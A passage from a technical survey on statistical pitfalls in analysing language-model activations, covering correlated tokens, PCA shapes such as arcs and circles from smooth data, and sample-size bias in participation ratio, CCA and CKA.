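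In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each activation onto the span of the activations before it, and 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of that 80% is automatic, since at a width of 4,096, 500 random vectors would capture 12% of noise with equal variance in every direction, and more if a few directions held most of the variance. They also found that the correlations and the estimated dimensionality change with position in the text, so tokens are not draws from a single distribution.

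For a mean, there is a simple correction. Suppose that each document contributes m tokens and that any two tokens from the same document have correlation ρ. The variance of a document's average is then (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m times the variance of one token, instead of 1/m. With n tokens in total, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 100 documents of 200 tokens each at ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 20.9, so the 20,000 tokens count as about 957 independent ones. The table shows other ways to collect 20,000 tokens at the same correlation.

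| Documents | Tokens per document | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10,526 |
| 200 | 100 | 1,835 |
| 100 | 200 | 957 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 198 |

With 100 documents, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/ρ, which is 1,000 for the illustrative ρ of 0.1, however long the documents are. Researchers can estimate ρ from their own centred data by averaging the dot product over pairs of tokens from the same document and dividing by the average squared length. This estimate averages over directions, and ρ can be much higher along some of them. Along a direction that tracks the topic, ρ might be 0.8, and the 20,000 tokens would then be equivalent to about 125 independent samples.

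The formula gives the effective sample size for estimating means, and that number cannot simply replace n in the formulas for eigenvalues. For normal data, the effective sample size for estimating the variance along a direction chosen in advance depends on ρ² instead of ρ, so the 20,000 tokens would be worth about 6,700. But PCA chooses its directions from the data. Suppose that d = 4,096, every direction has variance 1, and tokens have a correlation of 0.1 within documents and none between them. The population covariance is then the identity, so there are no real components. Random-matrix theory still predicts 100 sample eigenvalues between about 4.0 and 6.7, and the rest below 1.9. A researcher who used the edge for 20,000 independent samples, 2.11, as the cutoff would find exactly 100 "significant" components, one per document.

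Splitting the data in half by token would not expose the false components, because both halves would contain tokens from the same 100 documents and would therefore both show them.

### Splitting by document and template

The same leak can make a useless probe look excellent. Suppose we randomly assign one of two labels to each of the 100 documents from the last example, with 50 documents per label. We then train a difference-of-means probe on half the tokens of every document and test it on the other half. The expected accuracy is about 97%, because the probe has learned which documents carry which label. On new documents it would be 50%. All tokens from one document therefore have to go into the same part of the split, and the number of documents limits what we can conclude from the data.

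Prompts written from a template need the same care. The original persona-vector recipe samples ten responses to each of 100 combinations of prompt and question. If responses to the same combination had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 responses would estimate a mean only about as precisely as 182 independent ones. Any positive correlation between responses to different combinations would lower that number further. To test whether a direction generalizes to other wording, researchers have to hold out whole templates.

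Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, illustrate the limits of a convergence test. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 datasets. Each vector was the average difference in activations between paired answers that did and did not match a behaviour. Braun drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared the vector from each subset with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

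The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the cosine. If M is the squared length of the true difference and T is the total variance of a single pair's difference, the cosine between the vector from k pairs and the reference from all N is approximately

√((M + T/N) / (M + T/k)).

With no true difference, M = 0 and the cosine is √(k/N), which is 0.45 for 100 of 500 pairs and 0.55 for 150 of 500.

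When there is a real difference, the inflation is smaller. For a cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs, the formula gives T ≈ 31M. The cosine would then be about 0.85 with a separate set of 500 pairs and about 0.87 with the true direction. Likewise, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.91 with a separate set and 0.93 with the true direction. Braun's conclusion that a few hundred pairs give a fairly stable vector therefore still holds. But in the first case, two researchers who each collected their own 100 pairs would get vectors with a cosine of only about 0.76.

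All 500 pairs also had the same format, with the answer appended to the question. Braun compared seven prompt formats and found that they produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, though the vectors steered about equally well. Adding more pairs in one format makes the estimate converge on the direction for that format, which may not be the direction for the behaviour in general.

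### What does beating Marchenko-Pastur show?

EigenTrack, the hallucination detector of Ettori and colleagues, joins activations from several layers and measures how far their eigenvalues are from the Marchenko-Pastur law. Its sliding window works best at around 25 to 50 tokens. With 30 tokens and four layers of width 4,096, the ratio of dimensions to tokens, γ, would be about 546. At this ratio the law predicts 30 nearly equal eigenvalues, the largest only 19% above the smallest. The baseline is therefore a text whose tokens have almost orthogonal activations of equal length, which no ordinary sentence would match.

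Ettori and colleagues justify the baseline by noting that language models normalise their activations at every layer. Layer normalisation gives the coordinates within a single activation a mean of zero and a fixed spread. But the Marchenko-Pastur law requires the variance across tokens to be the same for every coordinate, and the coordinates to be uncorrelated with each other. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in the study also use a variant of layer normalisation that does not subtract the mean.

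The detector may work regardless. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94, and for a fixed window, a classifier can use the distance to the Marchenko-Pastur law like any other summary of the eigenvalues. Ettori and colleagues interpret a smaller distance during hallucination as a drift towards noise, which is harder to defend because they report no comparison with shuffled or permuted activations. Their hallucinated examples are also answers to questions unrelated to the passage, so the mismatched prompt could explain the change in the spectrum.

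Ettori's compression method keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the edge. The noise variance that sets the edge is an adjustable quantile of the observed eigenvalues. When the spectrum has no flat floor, the choice of quantile largely determines how many directions count as signal, as the difference between 218 and 970 shows. The compressed BERT-base had 81% fewer parameters and was 1.8% more accurate on average. These results are good evidence for the compression method, but they aren't evidence that the discarded directions were noise, because Ettori retrained the network after each cut.

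*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features from Gemma-2-2b with equal-variance Gaussian noise. The top 100 eigenvalues of the feature cloud followed a power law with an exponent of 0.47 at layer 12 and about 0.25 in the first and late layers. With an exponent of 0.47, the first eigenvalue is about 8.7 times the hundredth, compared with about 1.1 times for 16,384 random vectors of the model's width, 2,304. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found exponents of 0.54 to 0.72 in other SAE dictionaries. Sampling noise cannot explain such slopes, but any cloud with sufficiently unequal variances would differ from equal-variance noise in the same way, whether or not its directions mean anything. Raw activations had a shallower slope than the features.

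Li and colleagues chose a more suitable baseline for another claim, that features active in the same passages also lie close together. They grouped the features once by co-activity and once by direction, then shuffled the group labels, which leaves both groupings intact and breaks only the link between them. The observed agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. This shows that a link exists but does not measure its strength.

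### Better baselines

A good baseline removes only the feature of the data being tested. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares observed eigenvalues with those of simulated noise. In a common later version, the researcher shuffles each column of the data separately, which preserves each coordinate's values but breaks the dependence between coordinates. The researcher recomputes the eigenvalues, repeats this perhaps a few hundred times, and keeps the components whose observed eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same rank.

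Shuffling each coordinate separately accounts for unequal variances and extreme values. A coordinate with 59% of the variance still has 59% after shuffling, so it is no longer mistaken for a shared pattern. But several coordinates that spike together at the first token would still exceed the shuffled baseline, because shuffling separates their spikes. Activation coordinates are also correlated for many uninteresting reasons, so a large number of components may exceed the baseline.

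Shuffling individual tokens also destroys the dependence within documents. In the example with 100 false components, the shuffled data would have an edge near 2.11, and all 100 would exceed it. To avoid this, the researcher can shuffle in blocks, moving each document's 200 values together to another document's place, separately for each coordinate. The shuffled data then have the same 100 large eigenvalues as the original, so the false components no longer stand out. The split-half check also works if the halves share no documents.

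To test claims that go beyond the covariance, such as that activations form clusters, researchers can simulate Gaussian data with the same covariance and run the whole analysis on it. Li and colleagues did part of this when they compared the estimated entropy of the feature cloud with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. However, they calculated the Gaussian entropy from a formula, and their printed version lacks a factor of ½ before the sum of the log eigenvalues. Running the same entropy estimator on simulated Gaussian points would have been safer, because any bias in the estimator would then affect both estimates.

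Simulation requires a covariance matrix, and the sample covariance is a poor choice when γ is not small. For pure noise with 20,000 samples at a width of 4,096, the true eigenvalues are all 1, but the sample eigenvalues have a variance of 0.205. If we simulate 20,000 new samples from that estimate, their eigenvalues have a variance of 0.41, because the sampling error enters twice. The simulated data then look more structured than they should, so the test can miss real patterns. One alternative is to fit a smooth model of the spectrum and simulate from that. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) derives the sample eigenvalues to expect when data come from hidden features with power-law strengths. These could provide a more realistic reference than the Marchenko-Pastur law.

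## Can principal component plots show shapes that are not in the model?

Yes. When activations come in an order, such as by token, layer or date, and neighbours resemble each other, their principal components are usually waves. Plotting one wave against another gives an arc, a horseshoe or a loop, regardless of what the activations represent. These shapes do not fade as the sample grows, unlike the false components that independent noise produces.

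### Why smooth data produce waves

Let K be the n × n matrix of dot products between the centred activations x₁, …, xₙ, taken in order. If K u = λu and u has length 1, the entries of √λ u are the activations' positions along the corresponding principal component. The plot therefore depends only on how similar the activations are to each other.

Suppose that this similarity depends only on separation, so that the entry of K in row s and column t is c(s − t). Suppose also that the sequence wraps around, as December is followed by January. Now multiply K by a cosine wave with frequency ω = 2πk/n, where k is a whole number. Substituting t = s − u gives

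Σₜ c(s − t) cos(ωt) = Σᵤ c(u) cos(ωs − ωu) = [Σᵤ c(u) cos(ωu)] cos(ωs).

The sine terms cancel because c(u) = c(−u), so multiplying K by the cosine wave gives the same wave times a number. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of K. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, and plotting a sine against a cosine gives a circle. If similarity falls off smoothly with separation, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and the first two components place the items around a circle in the right order.

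In a sequence with two ends, the first component is roughly half a cosine wave and the second is roughly a full one. If θ runs from 0 to π along the sequence, these are cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more complicated Lissajous curves, the figures that two oscillations at right angles trace.

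### Random walks

In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step. The expected squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them, so again only separation matters. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the principal components for walks with far more dimensions than steps. The position along the kth component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is

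6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore has 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, even though the steps are independent and favour no direction. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely. A longer walk has the same proportions, so recording more steps does not remove the pattern.

Researchers used PCA to plot a network's weights over the course of training, and Hao Li and colleagues (2018) noted that two components held most of the variance. A random walk would have 76% of its variance in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with two real training runs. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. The first component was larger than in a pure walk, especially late in training, and the rest were similar. A linear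 classifier moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk at first, but by mid-training it resembled a walk with a pull towards a central point.

ResNet-50 reached 71% accuracy on held-out images, so it had learned something. Readers can't infer aimless training from a plot that looks like a random walk, or a simple training path from a smooth arc.

### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

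David Kendall described horseshoe shapes in archaeological data in 1970, and psychologists call them the Guttman effect. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes explained them using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, converted this to a dissimilarity that levels off at large distances, and mapped the members with multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

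Their explanation needs only one political dimension within each party. Members are spaced evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and each bill divides them at a random point, so the probability that two members disagree equals the distance between them. After the levelling-off, the first two components are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is a member's position. The sine turns back just before each end of the line, which bends the tips of the arc inwards into a horseshoe.

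The order of members along the horseshoe was real, and it broadly agreed with published ratings of how liberal each member was. But in the model, the horseshoe's second axis only repeats information from the first, so a researcher who named it "moderate versus extreme" would not have found a second political dimension.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which showed that smooth signals, or brief signals shifted in time, give oscillating components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows why with a Taylor expansion. Suppose that every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i has it earlier by a small time τᵢ. Its response is then

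aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where aᵢ is the neuron's strength. There is only one signal, but PCA also finds a component shaped like its derivative, which rises and then falls below zero. The same would happen if many coordinates of an activation peaked at slightly different layers or token positions.

### Layers, numbers and a handful of averages

In a transformer, each layer adds an update to a running total, so a random walk is a natural null model for activations plotted by layer. In the forum post *the purposeful drunkard*, a simulated walk in 5 dimensions still looks random when plotted on its first two principal components, but walks in 100 and 500 dimensions move steadily from one side to the other along a clear arc. Independent random updates would therefore give the same picture that the post's author had seen in plots of real activations, where it was read as two behaviours,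 one that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers.

The turning point of an arc can still be informative. One commenter on the post reported that in several systems that developed in stages, the turning point fell near the middle of their development, even when that point was far from the middle of the run. The commenter had only partly proved why this happens and advised caution.

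Numbers and dates also have an order. Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, represents the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U-shape, and that the shape had no causal role in the model's behaviour. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the curves that historical years should form if how often two years appear together depends only on the time between them. They found these curves, called Lissajous curves, in word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. They also proved that a linear probe can recover a position in time or space from a few of the waves that make up such curves, so a probe that recovers the year is not independent evidence for the shape in the plot.

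Many plots show only one average activation per concept, so seven concepts give at most six components. The table gives the share of variance that the first two components would have in a very wide model. The correlations for the two cyclic cases are the values before centring.

| How the averages are related | Plot | 7 averages | 12 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No fixed shape | 33% | 18% |
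| Cyclic, correlation 0.1 between neighbours only | Circle | 39% | 22% |
| Cyclic, correlation halves with each step | Circle | 61% | 44% |
| Random walk | Arc | 80% | 77% |

In the second row, each average is almost unrelated to the others, but it is slightly similar to two neighbours, which is enough to place all the averages in order on a circle. (Unrelated averages are all about equally far apart, so they form a simplex, a shape that also appears in claims about how models represent concepts.) A perfect circle can therefore appear even when the similarity is weak. Nor does a high share of variance show that the shape is meaningful, since the random walk has the highest share.

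### Circles of days and months

The best-known circular features come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from those directions alone and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, the plots for three of the groups showed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months, and one with the years of the 20th century.

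The search involved some selection, because Engels and colleagues first recognised the circles by eye. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, since the first component measured how strongly the group was active. They also scored 1,000 groups on how hard each was to split into simpler features. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, so the scores alone would not have singled them out.

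The days of the week can appear in the correct circular order by chance. If the labels had nothing to do with the positions, seven days would fall in the right order, in either direction, with probability 2/6!, or 1 in 360. A researcher who plotted seven noisy averages on every pair of the top five components in 32 layers would have 320 plots and should expect about 0.9 of them to show the correct order. For twelve months the probability is about 1 in 20 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation for an ordered circle of months.

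Smooth similarity explains the circle of months much better. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them, and that word embeddings trained on the same text form a circle. The circle remained even when they removed all the statistics on how often months occur together, because many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry enough information to reconstruct the calendar. The circle is therefore not a sampling accident, but it requires only that nearby months tend to appear in similar contexts.

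The years of the century are a more doubtful case because they do not repeat. Engels and colleagues plotted them on the third and fourth components. If the first component measures the strength of activity, these two could be the second and third waves of an open sequence, cos 2θ and cos 3θ. Those waves form a loop with crossing tails when plotted against each other, so the plot alone can't show that GPT-2 treats the century as a cycle.

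Even a real curved shape may be only part of the pattern. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, reanalysed a report that language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. In five of seven models, they found further groups of components matching the higher-frequency waves expected if similarity varies smoothly across a sphere. They also partly reconstructed the sky from word statistics in four astronomy books.

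### Separating an artefact from a finding

A researcher can **shuffle the concept labels** and repeat the whole analysis, including any rotation that aligns the data with a predicted shape. Storan and colleagues compared the first four components of month embeddings with the predicted waves and found an average cosine of 0.96. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.35 rather than zero, probably because almost any two patterns can be rotated to agree a little. A clear difference between the real and shuffled results shows that neighbouring concepts have similar representations, but it doesn't show that the model contains a circle for any reason beyond that similarity.

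Shuffling the points is the wrong test for layers or training steps. Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggested a version of parallel analysis, but a pure random walk would pass it as easily as correlated tokens from the same document do. A better null model randomly flips the sign of each layer's update and sums the updates again. If the arc still appears, it is not evidence of organised processing.

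The researcher can simulate smooth data by averaging the observed similarities at each separation and generating random data with those averages, then make the same plots. Only a departure from the simulated shape would point to something beyond smoothness. For the months of the year, Storan and colleagues found that such an average explained 87% of the variation in the co-occurrence statistics.

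To check a shape, researchers should project held-out data onto the original components instead of running a new PCA. Separate PCAs of two independent random walks would both show arcs, but in unrelated directions. If the steps varied equally in every direction, the first walk's top two components would capture on average only 0.05% of the second walk's variance at a width of 4,096.

Held-out points matter even more when a researcher fits a shape. Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe", a linear map from the top five principal components to points on a circle. If such a probe were fitted to only seven unrelated averages, it would explain about 83% (5/6) of the variance however the days were assigned to points on the circle. They used 49 prompts, but these contained only seven different days, so a stricter test would leave out every prompt about one day and predict its position.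 In a different, useful test, they projected phrases such as "very late on Monday" onto the components for plain weekdays. In Mistral 7B, the late phrases moved towards the next day and the early ones towards the previous day, so the model's similarity extends to times between the original points.

None of these checks shows that the model uses the circle, so testing that requires an intervention. GPT-2 had circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

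Engels and colleagues therefore moved the activation for one day to another day's point on the circle in Mistral and Llama. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, then measured how far the model's output shifted towards the answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five principal components. When they tried positions on and off the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

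The plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder, before choosing this task, also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the preference between the old and new answers to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained on the task (lower numbers favour the new answer). In layer 6, the same plane reached −2.32, while the probe trained on layer 8 had almost no effect, at 0.03. This is good evidence that the model reads the day from that plane, but not that it finds the answer by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition for such cyclic problems.

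## Do measures of dimensionality and similarity depend on the number of samples?

Researchers often use a single number to measure how many dimensions a layer's activations occupy, or how closely they resemble another layer's. The usual formulas for both can give very different results for 50 inputs than for 500 from the same source, mainly because they average over pairs of inputs and include each input paired with itself.

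### The participation ratio

The participation ratio is a soft count of dimensions:

PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ².

If 100 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) is 100. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes PR but raises the rank to 101. Estimating the eigenvalues from a finite sample leaves their sum correct on average but spreads them out, which raises the sum of their squares and lowers PR. For pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the true PR is 4,096, but the estimate from 1,000 activations is about 804.

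Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation for the naive estimate from n inputs and q neurons:

1/naive ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/true.

The result is smaller than any of the three numbers, as with resistors in parallel. The table gives the naive estimate for q = 4,096.

| True participation ratio | 48 inputs | 483 inputs |
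|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 45 |
| 100 | 32 | 81 |
| 200 | 38 | 137 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 302 |

The approximation assumes that n, q and the true value are all large, that activations have about the same length, and that neurons vary by about the same amount. If lengths differ, the effective n is ψn, where ψ is the square of the average ‖x‖² divided by the average ‖x‖⁴. For example, if a tenth of the activations are three times as long as the rest, ψ is 0.36, and 483 inputs count as 174.

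Solving the formula for the true value is possible in principle but works badly when the naive estimate is close to n. With 48 inputs, a naive estimate of 45 implies a true value of about 870, and an estimate of 46 implies about 1,500.

### Averaging only over distinct inputs

Chun and colleagues' correction is easiest to follow if the population mean is zero. The numerator of PR is then (E‖x‖²)² and the denominator is E[(x·y)²], where x and y are the activations for two independent inputs. The naive estimate of the denominator is

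(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)².

In n of these n² terms, i equals j and the term is ‖xᵢ‖⁴. If all activations have the same length, each of these terms is larger than the average term with i ≠ j by a factor equal to the true PR. With a true PR of 100 and 48 inputs, and with the average i ≠ j term counted as 1, the 48 terms with i = j add 4,800 to the sum and the other 2,256 terms add 2,256. The total is 7,056 instead of 2,304, so the denominator is about three times too large.

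The remedy is to leave out the self-pairs and divide by the number of terms that remain:

(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)², summed over i ≠ j.

The numerator needs the same treatment, so it becomes the average of ‖xᵢ‖²‖xⱼ‖² over i ≠ j.

An unknown mean complicates this, because subtracting the sample mean mixes every input into every centred activation. Chun and colleagues instead expand the centred quantities into averages over independent inputs x, y, z and w. The denominator becomes

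E[(x·y)²] − 2E[(x·y)(y·z)] + E[(x·y)(z·w)],

and the numerator becomes

E[‖x‖²‖y‖²] − 2E[‖x‖²(y·z)] + E[(x·y)(z·w)].

Each term is then estimated by averaging over all combinations of different inputs, so the method needs at least four. Software doesn't have to loop over the combinations. It can compute the full sum and subtract the cases where inputs coincide. For three indices this gives

Σ rᵢⱼₖ − Σ rᵢᵢⱼ − Σ rᵢⱼⱼ − Σ rᵢⱼᵢ + 2Σ rᵢᵢᵢ.

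The last term is there because the three subtractions remove each triple coincidence three times, when it should go only once.

If the neurons are also a sample, as in brain recordings, the same argument applies to them. A squared dot product is a sum over pairs of neurons, and the correction drops the pairs that match a neuron with itself. Language models usually don't need this step, because researchers can record every coordinate. The step also changes the quantity being estimated. For pure noise of width 4,096, correcting for inputs alone gives a dimensionality of about 4,096. Correcting for neurons too estimates the dimensionality of an infinitely wide layer, and the denominator of that estimate has an expected value of zero.

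The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio is slightly biased. Chun and colleagues measured this bias on simulated data with 50 true dimensions and a little noise. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50, with a very small bias when either number was very low. At 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the approximation predicts a naive estimate of only 29.

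They also ran a Llama 3 model of width 4,096 on FLORES+, a collection of translated sentences. They used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded the activation at the last token. In the final layer, the naive estimate of dimensionality depended heavily on the number of sentences, while the corrected one was nearly constant. Correcting only for the number of neurons did not help, as expected. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the naive estimate was far too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Finer differences between layers were visible in the corrected estimate but obscured in the naive one.

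### Other counts of dimensions

Other measures also depend on the number of samples. In the pure-noise example with 1,000 activations, the effective rank tr(S)/λ₁ is about 450 instead of 4,096, because the largest sample eigenvalue is larger than the true one. *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) uses an entropy-based measure called RankMe, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the kth singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. RankMe cannot exceed the smaller of the width and the sample count, so the paper's use of 30,000 examples is a sensible precaution.

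Counting eigenvalues above a cutoff makes the measured rank depend on an arbitrary choice. For a spectrum from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *GRADE* (2026) reports a rank of 269 with a cutoff of 0.0001 and 299 with 0.00001. It recommends the stable rank instead, which is another name for the effective rank. The stable rank needs no cutoff, but it still depends on the number of samples.

A simple check is to repeat the estimate with different sample counts. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) does this with 50, 100 and 200 pairs of prompts and finds that its rank estimate levels off at less than a quarter of the maximum possible. If the true participation ratio were 100, the naive estimate would climb from about 33 to 50 to 66 without levelling off. The paper also notes that the bootstrap, which redraws inputs with replacement, biases the rank downwards because each redraw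 contains only about 63% of the distinct inputs. The bootstrap would also undermine the correction for self-pairs, since two copies of one input would count as different inputs.

When a larger sample is impractical, a dimensionality estimate can still be reported as a description of the sample. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) found that about 96 to 107 directions captured 95% of the variance of gradients in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The estimates used only 200 samples, and the leading directions did not agree between halves of the data, so the paper does not treat these numbers as properties of the models.

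Noise in the individual data points has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the dimensionality of token representations, each averaged over several contexts. The error in each average spreads over all d directions and raises PR towards d. If ten directions have variance 1 and averaging leaves noise of variance 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates, PR is about 245 instead of 10, even with unlimited tokens. The noise varied by a factor of 700 between the models compared, so it could have reversed their order. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and uses the covariance between the two sets of averages, in which independent errors cancel.

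### Why canonical correlation finds a perfect match

To compare two layers or two models, researchers run both on the same n inputs, which gives two matrices X and Y with n rows each. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of X's columns and of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the average correlation across pairs serves as a similarity score.

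CCA gives the same result if either activation matrix is multiplied on the right by any invertible matrix. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) presented this invariance as an advantage, because the next layer usually applies a linear transformation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that the invariance makes any score that has it useless when the number of samples, n, is no larger than the width. Suppose X and Y are activation matrices with one row per sample. If the n rows of X are linearly independent, the equation Xw = t has a solution for every list t of n numbers, so some weighted sum of X's columns reproduces any column of Y exactly, and every canonical correlation is 1. More generally, if X and X′ both have width d and rank n, then X′ = XA for some invertible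 A. Any score with this invariance therefore rates X and X′ as equally similar to Y, even if X comes from a trained network and X′ is noise.

CCA can find perfect correlations in pure noise even when the number of inputs n exceeds the layer width d. Two unrelated sets of d columns must share some directions if 2d exceeds n − 1, so at a width of 4,096, the perfect correlations persist until n reaches about 8,200. With 20,000 inputs, the largest correlation between two unrelated layers of noise would still be about 0.81, and the average squared correlation about 0.20.

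A variant called SVCCA first reduces each matrix to the principal components that explain a fixed share of the variance. This helps only if SVCCA keeps far fewer components than there are inputs. In pure noise with 1,000 activations, it takes about 760 components to explain 90% of the variance, and the average squared correlation between two unrelated layers would be about 0.76.

### Centred kernel alignment

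Kornblith and colleagues proposed a measure that first compares the inputs with each other within each layer. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the n × n tables of dot products between centred activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, is

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²)).

CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a layer's activations does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does, so the theorem about CCA does not apply to it. CKA also matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks where CCA failed.

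However, the diagonals of K and L contain squared lengths, which are positive whatever the network does. In a wide layer with few inputs, the other entries are small by comparison, so both tables look like multiples of the identity matrix and therefore like each other. For independent noise of widths d₁ and d₂, CKA is about

1 / √((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)).

For two layers of width 4,096, this gives 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.17 with 20,000.

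The chance level for real activations follows from their participation ratios. If we shuffle the order of the inputs in one table, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1),

where PR_X and PR_Y are the naive estimates. Two layers with a true PR of 100 would have a chance level of 0.68 with 48 inputs and 0.17 with 483. This also explains an odd result in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), where adding random noise to a language model's representations raised their CKA. Noise raises the participation ratio, and with it the chance level.

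The debiased estimator, from Song and colleagues (2012), again averages only over distinct inputs. Let K⁰ and L⁰ be the tables of dot products before centring, with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a vector of ones. Then

H(K, L) = [tr(K⁰L⁰) + (**1**ᵀK⁰**1**)(**1**ᵀL⁰**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK⁰L⁰**1**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) H(L, L)). The second and third terms in H do the work of centring. Unlike ordinary CKA, the result can be slightly negative.

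*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, and the noise formula gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000.

They then compared two image classifiers with human brain recordings made while people looked at the same pictures. Shuffling the pictures barely changed ordinary CKA for functional MRI, and did not change it at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered MRI data, but it showed no alignment for MEG. The apparent similarity between the classifiers and the MEG recordings therefore did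 not depend on which picture a person was seeing.

Language models can produce equally misleading scores. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), blocks of a GPT-2 Small with random weights had a CKA of 0.98, in batches of 256 examples, with blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large. The score was high because of the large diagonal entries.

Debiasing H does not make CKA unbiased, because CKA is a ratio. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend estimating the squared distance between the two tables instead, which can be done without bias. The estimator's error depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons, and not directly on how complex the inputs are. But this distance changes if one layer's activations are larger, so it cannot replace CKA in every comparison.

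### When the neurons are a sample too

Murphy and colleagues took the zero score for random matrices as evidence that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, objected that this holds only when the true similarity is zero. If the two systems really are similar, recording few neurons lowers the debiased score by a factor of about

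1 / √((1 + (PR_X − 1)/q_X)(1 + (PR_Y − 1)/q_Y)),

where the participation ratios are the true ones and q_X and q_Y are the numbers of neurons recorded. Two samples of 50 neurons from the same 100-dimensional population would score about 0.34 instead of 1.

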